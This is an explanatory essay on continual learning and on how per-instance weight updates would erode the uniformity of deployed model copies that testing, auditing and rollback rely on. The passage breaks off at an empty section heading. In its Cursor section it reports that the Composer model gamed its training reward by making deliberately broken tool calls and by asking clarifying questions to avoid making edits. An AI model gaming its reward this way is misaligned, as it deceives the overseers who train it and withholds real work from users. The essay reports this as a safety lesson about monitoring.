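# Continual learning and the divergence of deployed AI copies

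## What do identical copies of a tested model make possible?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. How it responds to an input depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Current models have billions of them. When training ends, the developer saves the complete set of weights as a checkpoint. To serve many users at once, the developer loads the same checkpoint onto many machines. Each running copy, together with its current conversation or task, is called an instance.

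Developers of today's large models normally don't change the weights after release, so every instance runs the same weights as the tested checkpoint. This condition can be called copy uniformity. In continual learning, a system keeps learning after release from what it encounters in use. Researchers are working on models that would do this by changing their own weights. If each instance changed its weights separately, copies of the same checkpoint would diverge. How serious that would be depends on what uniformity provides now and how uniform today's copies are.

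Copies with identical weights can still differ, because each instance also holds information outside its weights. The context window is all the text that a model can refer to while it produces a response, including the response itself. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares it to working memory. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context window of one million tokens for each of four current Claude models. That is more than 2,300 pages by the rule of thumb in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum essay that equates 128,000 tokens with a 300-page book. But the window empties when the conversation ends. Many products therefore add stored memory, in which software around the model writes notes or summaries to a file or database and puts them back into the context window when a later conversation begins. The notes can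 grow very long, but the model's weights stay the same. The essay likens this arrangement to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones and relies on a notebook.

### From training to replacement

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Fazl Barez, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual life of a model as a sequence of four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing a model means making no further changes to its weights. The paper's example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Its developer trains it on code up to some date, freezes it, tests whether it will write malware or help exploit known vulnerabilities, and releases it. Users then work with the same CodeBot for months while the developer collects feedback, trains and tests a second version, and replaces the first with it.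 Neither version learns while people are using it.

Documentation for developers describes the same cycle from the customer's side. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID names one fixed snapshot whose weights and configuration the company does not update, and a changed version ships under a new ID. OpenAI also offers snapshots to keep performance and behaviour consistent, according to its developer page *GPT-6 Astra*. These commitments are to programmers who name a version in their code. For some older Claude models, a shorter alias points to the newest dated snapshot, so a program that calls the alias can get a different model from one day to the next. Barez writes more generally that today's model may be computationally identical to yesterday's, but that there is little transparency about how often models are updated.

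Copies that match each other usually also match the tested checkpoint, but not always. When a developer replaces the weights of all instances overnight (a fleet-wide update), the copies remain identical to each other but no longer run the checkpoint that the testers examined. Full copy uniformity requires the copies to match both each other and the tested checkpoint.

### Testing, auditing and replacing

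Suppose evaluators send one dangerous request to fresh instances 3,000 times and never receive the dangerous answer. If the true chance of that answer is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. The evaluators can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. If all copies have the same weights, this bound applies to every copy given the same request in the same set-up, so the number of tests needed is the same for ten copies as for ten million. If a thousand instances each had different weights, and nobody knew anything about how those weights differed, the same assurance about each instance would take three million tries.

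Government testing relies on copies being identical. Barez describes an AI safety institute's procedure in four steps: the institute receives model *M* from the developer, tests it, and writes a report on it, and then *M* is either released to users or not. The report is informative because the model released is the model that was tested. Identical copies also share any flaw the testers miss, and an attack that works on one copy has a good chance of working on another. But a repair can also be applied to every copy.

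An audit also needs to identify exactly which model was examined, and a checkpoint makes this easy. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single bit of one weight changes the string, and for the functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same string. An auditor can print the hash in the report, and anyone who has the file can check in minutes or hours that it is the one examined. Customers of a commercial service don't have the file. They see only a model ID and must trust the company to have loaded the corresponding model. On an older version of its *all models* page, Anthropic promised that models with the same snapshot date were identical on every platform, including Amazon's and Google's. Such a promise is useful, and customers could verify it if they had a hash and some evidence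 of what the servers are running.

Identical copies of a tested model also let a developer replace a bad release by loading the previous checkpoint onto every machine, an operation known as rollback. The previous checkpoint has its own test results and months of use behind it, so the developer knows fairly well how it will behave. Rollback erases no learning from the copies' weights, because those weights did not change during deployment. It also does not undo what the bad release did while in use, such as writing notes to stored memory.

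An organisation vets an employee once, before the first day of work, by checking references, qualifications and perhaps a criminal record. The employee then picks up skills that nobody tested for, along with habits, loyalties and possibly grievances, and after five years the personnel file is partly out of date. The employer cannot learn about one recruit by testing another, and cannot return an employee to how he was last year. Organisations make up for this with probation, supervision, divided responsibilities and repeated review, all of which cost money and work imperfectly. With a frozen model, the developer can skip much of that, at least as far as the weights are concerned. Some writers on AI safety have argued that AI systems are easier than people to study and correct because they can be copied.

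### Which parts of a system can change

To say precisely what stays the same, it helps to have notation. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe a deployed system by an internal state *z*. The state can include earlier inputs and outputs, memories, weights and other settings. Given an input *x*, the system draws its output from a probability distribution

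p(· | *z*, *x*),

where the dot stands for any output that the system could produce. Both the input and the state matter, so one question can meet with different answers at different times even though the question has not changed. After each turn of a conversation an update rule computes the next state from the input, the output and any feedback from the environment. In a frozen system the rule does nothing: *z* keeps its initial value through all turns and all sessions, and the distribution depends on *x* alone. Pacchiardi and colleagues call the result temporal and user invariance. It does not matter when someone asks, or who.

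They then sort continual learning by the place where the change happens:

- In-context learning (CL1) accumulates information over the turns of one session. A programmer shows the model a naming convention, and the model follows it until the session closes.
- Storage-based learning (CL2) writes to an external store that later sessions can read. Chatbot memory belongs here, and so do the files of instructions that coding agents keep and edit.
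- Parameter-based learning (CL3) modifies the system's parameters in response to experience, and the modification persists. Usually this means the weights, though the definition also takes in changes to how an agent's components connect.

One system can combine several levels. Storage and parameters can change centrally for all users or separately for each user, and that choice matters as much as the level for keeping copies uniform. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude one-off events, such as a customer deliberately training a model further on its own data or the release of a new version, because they are concerned with continuous and automatic adaptation.

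In ordinary usage, including Barez's, a model is frozen if its weights are fixed. Pacchiardi and colleagues use the word more strictly. For them, a chatbot that can refer back to the previous message is not frozen, because its state has changed. The two usages fit together if the state is written as *z* = (θ, *c*, *m*), where θ is the weights, *c* the context and *m* stored memory. Copy uniformity is then the claim that every instance has the same θ as the tested checkpoint. The context and memory can still differ between instances, and both vary a great deal in the assistants people use every day.

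Copies with identical weights can still fail in ways that a test of fresh instances with short prompts would miss. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that learning in context alone already causes such failures in current models: capabilities decline over very long contexts, and safety training can fail over the course of a conversation. But identical weights still help anyone who has to investigate or repair a system, because *c* and *m*, unlike θ, consist mostly of text that people can read, copy into another instance, or delete. If a system retrieves a harmful document, as Barez notes, someone can remove the document, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern that learning has put into the weights. An investigator can't tell what the model will do next by reading a million tokens of context, but may be able to use them to recreate the situation and watch what the model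 does.

### How copies with equal weights already differ

Some of the variation between instances is deliberate. A company that builds a product on a model writes a system prompt, a block of standing instructions at the start of the context, and connects tools such as a web browser or a customer database. A tutor for children and an agent that runs commands on a server can have identical weights. The user's conversation then adds to the context, and so does any stored memory from earlier sessions. The developer may also change the software that serves the model. Anthropic says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the model ID stays the same, and that such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

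Sampling can make outputs differ even when everything else is equal. At each step the model computes a score for every possible next token, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the highest-scoring tokens. With scores *l* and temperature *T*, the probability of token *i* is proportional to exp(*l*ᵢ/*T*), so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the top token. At zero, the software always takes the top token. Above zero, one instance given the same question twice will often produce two different texts. Both come from the same distribution, so testers can account for the variation by repeating the test.

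The variation persists even at temperature zero, where it should vanish. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports an experiment in which researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most frequent of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth, May 11, 1918. They diverged at the 103rd token, where the model gave his birthplace; 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

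The cause is the way computers round numbers. They store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model computes a huge number of such sums. For efficiency, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the routines that run on the graphics processor, known as kernels, divide up the sums differently for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same request produces very slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. This usually doesn't change the text, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, it can reverse their order. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so the texts diverge from there on.

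Thinking Machines Lab attributes variation in a model's output for the same request to differences in the batch it is processed in, rather than to the more popular explanation, that parallel processor cores finish in an unpredictable order. The forward pass of a language model, which computes each next token, gives identical results when the whole batch is identical, but the other requests in a user's batch vary. When the researchers substituted kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions came out the same, but generation was slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the better of two deterministic versions, neither of which the lab had put much effort into optimising. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes LLM-42, a design that reduces the slowdown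 by enforcing determinism only for the traffic that needs it, and concludes that exact reproducibility is an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit.

Identical copies of a model can score differently on the same test when they run on different hardware or with different batch sizes. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models of 7 or 8 billion weights at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token. They used twelve configurations, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve configurations. In the 32-bit format FP32, the standard deviation was zero. At one point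 where two runs diverged, the first gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so they encounter many such near-ties.

The nine-point figure on AIME'24 amounts to fewer than three problems, since the test has only thirty. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points. Still, the result shows that evaluators who run a small test once at temperature zero may mistake the effects of rounding for a property of the model. Raising the temperature does not remove the effect. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that numerical differences then shift the token probabilities themselves, which could affect auditing. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) separates this numerical variation from the randomness of sampling. Fixing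 the random seed controls only the sampling, so removing the numerical variation also requires deterministic kernels and serving that does not depend on the batch.

Rounding differences do not accumulate in a model whose weights are fixed. They can change one conversation, and perhaps a later one through stored memory, but a fresh instance starts from the same weights. If conversations updated the weights, an instance could learn from a token that came out differently only because the server was busy. Two instances with the same users and the same questions might then slowly diverge.

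### What equal weights guarantee

Two instances with the same θ have the same probability distribution over outputs, apart from rounding, if they also have the same system prompt, context, inserted memory, input and sampling settings. If the hardware and software also match and the kernels do not depend on batch size, the distributions match exactly, and at temperature zero the instances produce identical text.

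Copies with identical weights can still behave differently in different contexts, and their being identical does not show whether the test contexts resemble those in use. A model that refuses a request in the laboratory may comply after two hours of persuasion, or when given a tool that the testers never connected. Uniformity ensures that the testers' findings, good or bad, are about the same weights that everyone is using, but it does not make those weights safe.

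Identical copies may be most useful to investigators. If a customer's instance deletes a database it should have left alone, engineers can use the checkpoint and a full log of what the instance received, including tool responses, to reproduce the situation. They can give a new instance the same text and run the step that caused the deletion a hundred times to see whether that outcome was rare or typical. They can also remove one paragraph from the context and try again. All of this can be done months later, and an outside auditor can repeat it. If the instance had been changing its own weights, the engineers would also need a saved copy of the weights from the moment of the deletion.

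## How can a deployed model change its own weights?

A deployed model can change its weights by gradient descent, the method used to train it. Software compares the model's output with a target and computes a loss, which grows with the error. It then computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise as each weight increases, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

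### One update in two copies

Consider a model with a single weight *w* that answers an input *x* with *wx*. If the target is *y* and the loss is ½(*wx* − *y*)², the gradient is (*wx* − *y*)*x*. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update is

*w* ← *w* − 0.1 (*wx* − *y*)*x*.

Two copies start from a checkpoint with *w* = 1. The first is trained on *x* = 1 with the target 2. It outputs 1, so the gradient is −1 and the weight moves to 1.1. The second is trained on *x* = 1 with the target 0, so its gradient is +1 and its weight moves to 0.9. The delta, meaning the difference from the checkpoint, is +0.1 for the first copy and −0.1 for the second. On *x* = 3, which neither copy was trained on, they now output 3.3 and 2.7. Training on one input has changed the output for another, which is how learning generalises and also why it is hard to list everything that an update to a large model will affect.

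If each copy then learns from the other's example, the first moves from 1.1 to 0.99 and the second from 0.9 to 1.01. They have now learned from the same two examples but still differ because they learned from them in a different order. To keep copies identical, a developer would normally compute an update once and distribute the result.

For a language model, the target is usually the next token of a text, and the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. Any text supplies its own targets, so a deployed model can train on whatever it reads without anyone labeling the text.

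### Training on the text being read

Most large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which gathers information from every earlier token, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that holds much of what the model learned in training. Because attention uses every earlier token, the computation per token grows with the length of the text. Recurrent networks avoid this by compressing earlier tokens into a fixed-size state, but they lose detail.

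Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, made that state a small model with weights *W* of its own. Their test-time training layer takes a gradient step on each token *x*ₜ as it arrives:

*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓ(*W*ₜ₋₁; *x*ₜ),

where η is the learning rate and ℓ measures how well the small model predicts one transformed version of the token from another. Ordinary training, which the researchers call the outer loop, fixes the two transformations and so determines what is worth storing. The inner loop, which changes *W*, runs afresh on every text, so two instances that read different documents have different *W*. In models of 125 million to 1.3 billion weights, prediction kept improving as the context grew, as it does in a transformer, while Mamba, a well-known recurrent design, stopped improving after 16,000 tokens. The more powerful of the two versions was held back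 by the time it spent moving data in and out of memory.

A later design trains some of the model's own MLPs instead of the special layer. In the main experiments of *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), the model takes one gradient step on its average next-token loss after every 1,000 tokens or so. Attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens, so the model retains older information only in its updated weights. To prepare the model for these updates, the researchers have it update itself in the same way on each training text, and they adjust its starting weights to reduce the loss measured during that process. In a small trial, the updates helped only slightly without this preparation, but with it the model did almost as well as one with full attention. A 3-billion-weight model trained on 164 billion tokens benefited from longer contexts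 in the same way as a transformer with full attention, and was 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens.

Tandon and colleagues let only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks change, because updating the attention layers made training unstable. They added a second MLP to each of these blocks and kept it fixed to preserve earlier knowledge. The model also trains on its own output each time it writes enough tokens to fill a batch. Rounding differences between busy and quiet servers could therefore affect an instance's weights, but only for as long as the instance keeps those weights.

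Developers may not need a new architecture to let a deployed model update its own weights. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) reuses the MLP blocks that existing models have. According to *Select-TTT* (2026), the method keeps two of the three matrices in such a block fixed and updates the third, which produces the block's output, after each chunk of text. The model then processes the next chunk with the updated matrix.

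The weights do change, but the changes normally last only about as long as a context window. *ATLAS* (2025) uses the name "test time memorization" because typically no skill carries over to a new context once the memory is cleared.

### Titans and Hope

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) puts the changing weights in a separate module, a small network *M* beside an attention layer with a short window. *M* stores associations between keys and values, two vectors computed from each token. The loss is the squared error when *M* predicts the value from the key. Its gradient measures how surprising the input is, since input unlike anything *M* has stored produces a large error and a large update. In the toy model, too, the first copy's error on its example falls from 1 the first time to 0.9 the second, so the second update is smaller.

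A surprising sentence may be followed by unsurprising ones that matter just as much. Titans therefore carries some of the surprise forward in a running total *S*, and lets old contents fade:

*S*ₜ = ηₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(*M*ₜ₋₁; *x*ₜ)

*M*ₜ = (1 − αₜ)*M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ.

Here ηₜ sets how long surprise persists, θₜ how strongly the new token counts, and αₜ how much the module forgets; at αₜ = 1 it forgets everything. All three depend on the input. To recall something, the model runs a query through *M* without updating it. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens. In one version of a test that hides an item in 16,000 tokens of other text, the best Titans variant found the item 95.2% of the time, while three recurrent competitors, including test-time training layers, scored zero. Outside researchers had trouble checking such results because, according to *Titans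 Revisited* (2025), the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

A module that learns quickly also quickly overwrites what it learned earlier. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes using parts that learn at different speeds. It describes a transformer as having only the two extremes, with attention adapting at every token and MLPs never adapting after training. Its Hope architecture replaces the single MLP with a chain of them, each accumulating gradients over a fixed number of tokens before making one update. One block might update every 500 tokens and another every 50,000. If new material overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still hold it, and the design provides a way to recover it. In one variant, the fast blocks return to a learned starting state when their context ends.

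*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that the largest test of Hope used 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens. In a separate experiment, the researchers added the chained MLPs to an existing Llama model with 8 billion weights and trained it on 15 billion more tokens. One task was to learn to translate two little-documented languages, first Manchu and then Kalamang. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost its ability to translate Manchu when it was given Kalamang. It did nearly as well with three levels of MLPs as a model that had learned only one of the languages.

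Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, was unimpressed. In *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, he says that Hope probably just makes the model forget a little less, and that such systems still depend on people feeding them neatly packaged data. Ali Behrouz, Hope's lead author, also doubted that it would be enough.

### Updates meant to last

Test-time training makes temporary changes by default. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, which aims to make permanent ones. Given a passage, the model writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of the passage's implications. Software then trains the model on that list.

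SEAL uses an outer loop to train the model to write useful self-edits. The model writes several, the software applies each one to a separate copy of the model, and the copies answer questions about the passage without seeing it. The software then trains the model to write more self-edits like those that helped. The researchers tried two standard reinforcement learning algorithms for this and found them unstable, so they trained only on the successful self-edits.

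On questions from the reading test SQuAD, asked without the passage, accuracy was 33.5% after training on the passage alone and 47.0% after training on the model's own notes. Notes written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, helped less than the model's own. In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights chose its own training settings for visual puzzles, and 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before the outer loop. The test was small, with five edits on each of eight puzzles (29 successes out of 40), and it used only puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings. A follow-up on an 8-billion-weight model, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the software around the model. In both studies, self-edits can only supply training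 data and settings.

SEAL stores what it learns in an adapter. The common form is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If *B* is 4,096 × 8 and *A* is 8 × 4,096, the adapter has 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. A service could train one such adapter on each user's documents and corrections and load it when that user returns. The delta is a small separate file, and removing it restores the original model exactly.

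Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook and says it is about the size of a short phone video. Adapters can change a model only so much, just as no reasonable number of notes would turn a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. Google already lets customers train adapters for its Gemini models, but training an adapter counts as continual learning only when the service keeps retraining it automatically as the user works.

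### Learning from how users react

The methods so far train the model on text. A deployed model could also learn from whether people liked what it did, through reinforcement learning. The software assigns a reward to each response and changes the weights to make highly rewarded responses more likely. The learning is online if this continues while people use the model, with rewards based on their ratings, the suggestions they accept or reject, or their next messages.

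Suppose a model chooses between two replies, A and B, whose scores are equal, so that each has a probability of 50%. It sends A, and the user approves. Approval counts as a reward of 1 and disapproval as −1, and the user doesn't have to explain either. The simplest rule changes each score by the learning rate times the reward times the gradient of log *p*(A) with respect to that score. With a learning rate of 0.1, A's score rises by 0.05 and B's falls by 0.05, which raises the probability of A to 52.5%. In a copy whose user disapproved of the same reply, it would fall to 47.5%.

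A user's written reaction can carry more information than a rating, which carries very little. *Test-Time Adaptation of Reasoning Strategies with Bayesian Nonparametric Memory* (2026) cites recent work that distils later user messages into the weights. Distillation trains one model to match another's output probabilities. Here both can be the same model, which is trained to match, without seeing the user's correction, the probabilities it produces when it does see it. It thus learns to respond as though it had already been corrected.

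If a chatbot updated on every piece of feedback, Transformer notes, hostile users could easily teach it racism, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. Pooling reactions from many users reduces any one person's influence, but a mistake in the pooled update then affects every user.

### Catastrophic forgetting

When a neural network trains on something new, it often loses the ability to do what it learned before. Researchers described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, more than 35 years ago. It can happen even when the old and new tasks do not conflict. For example, suppose a model has two weights and outputs *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Its first task is to output 1 for the input (1, 0), which it does with the weights (1, 0). Its second task is to output 0 for the input (1, 1). The weights (1, −1) would solve both tasks, but gradient descent on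 the second task alone lowers both weights equally and stops at (0.5, −0.5). The model now gives the right output for the second task, but its output for the first has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

Each of the main remedies works on this example. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones, so training on both tasks moves the weights to (1, −1). Another approach penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The first task used only *w*₁, so the penalty holds *w*₁ still and lets *w*₂ move, which also leads to (1, −1). The third approach leaves the old weights unchanged and puts new learning in a separate module such as an adapter. This protects the first task completely as long as the system switches the module on only when it is needed.

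Replay becomes impractical if a system must store and revisit everything it has seen, and much of the research is therefore about what to keep. *CAMR* (2026) tested a selective form of replay on a stream of 100,000 facts from Wikidata edits, in their original order. This method recalled the facts better than the other methods tested. At 150,000 facts, it also outperformed an adapter retrained with the full history. By then, the adapter had begun to do worse on rephrased questions and on facts that should not have changed.

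Sources disagree about how badly large models forget. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the machine learning blog Infinite Faculty, argues that scale and broad pretraining have greatly reduced the problem. It points out that developers train language models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the last. The essay adds that apparently lost knowledge often survives in a network's inner layers and is fairly easy to recover. Transformer, however, reports some evidence that larger language models forget more. The argument from training stages is persuasive for updates that a developer designs, with old material mixed in and tests along the way. It is weaker for a copy that learns from whatever its user sends, and such a copy may forget some of its safety training.

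Preventing forgetting is also not enough. A network can lose plasticity, meaning that earlier training makes it worse at learning new things. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, current models are weakest at cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next one easier to learn.

### Eight methods on one model

Most of these proposals were tested on different models and tasks, which makes them hard to compare. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) ran eight methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Two of the methods rewrite instructions instead of changing the weights, four retrain all the weights, and two change or add only a small set of weights. After each stage of learning, the researchers tested the model on every stage. If *R*ᵢⱼ is the accuracy on stage *j* after learning stage *i*, and *k* is the last stage,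 then the average of *R*ₖⱼ − *R*ⱼⱼ over the earlier stages measures forgetting. A negative value means that later learning damaged earlier skills.

The first trial covered tool use, financial questions and biology in turn, with 500 examples of each. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the system prompt, gained almost 40% on the financial questions and lost nearly all of it during the biology stage. So forgetting does not require a change in the weights. SDFT, which trains a model on new examples while keeping its output probabilities close to those of its previous version, was the only method to finish at or above its starting level on all three tasks.

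SDFT did much worse when old knowledge had become false. The test used facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, along with others that had stayed the same. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers and reinforces those that beat the group's average, learned some of the changes without a matching loss elsewhere. Rewriting the prompt got the best score of any method on the changed facts, but that score was only 0.24.

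GRPO's advantage disappeared when the reward was unreliable. In a trial where the model predicted share prices from company filings, GRPO lowered accuracy on both past and future years, while SDFT raised accuracy on future years to about 62%. As a reward, user reactions are probably more like share prices than checked facts, because people approve of wrong answers and abandon good ones for reasons unrelated to the model. In-Place test-time training, which reset after every input, made little difference to performance in any of these trials.

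In the most realistic trial, an agent carried out chains of actions in an email program, where each action depended on the one before. An untrained Qwen3-8B completed no chain longer than one step. After training on a stronger agent's successful runs, it completed 40% of three-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. A larger model with 32 billion weights improved from 32.4% to 46.5% on three-step chains when given only a written playbook. Results from one small model can't show which method is best, but the study makes it unlikely that a single update rule will serve every purpose, so a deployed system may well combine several.

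### Who receives an update, how long it lasts and where it goes

How similar deployed copies stay depends less on the learning algorithm than on the scope, duration and location of each update. Scope is whether the update applies to one session, one user, one organisation or all instances. Duration is how long the update lasts, from a few thousand tokens to the life of the product. Location is which weights the update may change. The table lists the usual choices for each method.

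| Method | Scope | Duration | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | One session | Until the context is cleared | A small model inside a layer, or some MLP weights |
| Titans | One session | Until the memory is cleared | The memory module |
| Hope | One session | Short in fast blocks, longer in slow ones | Nearly all weights, at different rates |
| SEAL | Whoever receives the trained adapter | Until someone removes it | The adapter |
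| Adapter trained on a user's data | One user or organisation | Across sessions | The adapter |
| Online reinforcement learning | All instances if reactions are pooled, otherwise one user | Until a later update changes it | An adapter or all weights |

Developers can combine these choices in other ways. They could save a Titans memory module at the end of a session and reload it the next day, or send a SEAL adapter to every customer at once.

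Suppose testers ran the toy model at *w* = 1 and recorded an answer of 3 for *x* = 3. After a fleet-wide update to 1.1, every copy answers 3.3. The copies now differ from the tested version but not from each other, so the old result is out of date, but one new test covers them all. With per-instance updates, one copy answers 3.3 and another 2.7, and testers learn little about one by testing the other. An update for one organisation falls between these cases, because its employees share the same weights but other organisations use different ones.

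If the update disappears when the session ends, both copies answer 3 again the next morning. The copies differ only until then, but a session can last long enough for an agent to do damage. An investigator can reconstruct the weights at any point in the session from the checkpoint, the update rule and the session's full text, if the arithmetic is reproducible. If the update persists across sessions, the investigator needs either a saved copy of the weights or a record of everything the instance has learned from since the checkpoint.

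## Will each deployed copy get weights of its own?

As of October 2026, no widely used assistant built on a frontier model (one of the most capable available) is known to change its weights separately for each user. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, published in June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that the online learners shipped so far had all learned the same thing from millions of people. Some products update the weights for everyone several times a day, and some organisations train their own models. Separate weights for each user would cost more to serve, and researchers disagree about whether anyone needs them.

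### Assistants that take notes

Companies advertise their newest assistants as learning from the people who use them. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI introduced Dots, agents that work on a user's tasks around the clock. *OpenAI's Dots explained*, in The Indian Express, reports that each Dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own cloud computer, learns from feedback, and can carry context from a ChatGPT conversation into Slack. *OpenAI představila Dots*, on the Czech news site iDNES.cz, quotes OpenAI as saying that Dots learn continuously from feedback. Neither report mentions a change to the weights. Stored memory could account for everything they describe, and OpenAI offers developers fixed snapshots of the same model, so the feedback probably goes into memory rather than the weights. OpenAI could settle this by saying where it stores what a Dot learns.

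Other assistants also rely on memory. ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and Anthropic's Claude Code takes notes on their preferences (Hornstein, *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*). Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* (2026) calls today's continual learning "entirely explicit" because it relies on stored text. The results can be clumsy. In the essay's example, Claude ends an answer about fruit flies by relating it to the user's job search.

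Several start-ups want to go further. Jessy Lin of Engram, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, wants to put the context of a particular job into the weights as deeply as ordinary training would. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Their target, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, is a model with a trillion weights that keeps learning. So far these are ambitions, and a venture capital firm's podcast is unlikely to include the doubts about them.

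### Cursor's updates for everyone

The clearest case of a commercial language model learning from use is at Cursor, a maker of programming tools that SpaceX has bought for $60 billion, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains it on those decisions. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

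0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

This method needs frequent releases. The gradient formula holds only for suggestions that the current weights produced, so after each update Cursor must release the new checkpoint to users before it can collect more usable data. In September 2025 one such round took 1.5 to 2 hours, which would allow 12 to 16 checkpoints a day.

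Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks, goes through a similar cycle in about five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) describes the steps. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, converts their reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. In a live comparison, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest and reported by the company itself, but Cursor doesn't need large gains from each round because it can repeat the cycle several times a day.

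Composer also learned to exploit flaws in the reward. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid the negative reward by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed the second problem when monitoring showed a fall in the share of responses containing edits, and they corrected the reward. They could detect the fall because every user had the same model. In a copy that served one programmer, a similar fall could easily be mistaken for a week in which the programmer needed fewer edits.

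Cursor's method would not work for one user at a time. Jackson and colleagues say that the training signal is noisy and that progress requires large batches. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025, or about 33 million in two hours. A programmer who triggered 1,000 requests a day would need about 90 years to reach 33 million. Patel argues more generally that a person may learn plenty from one working session, but that the session contains too little data to improve a model by gradient descent. Per-user weights will need a method that learns from far fewer examples.

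### One model for one organisation

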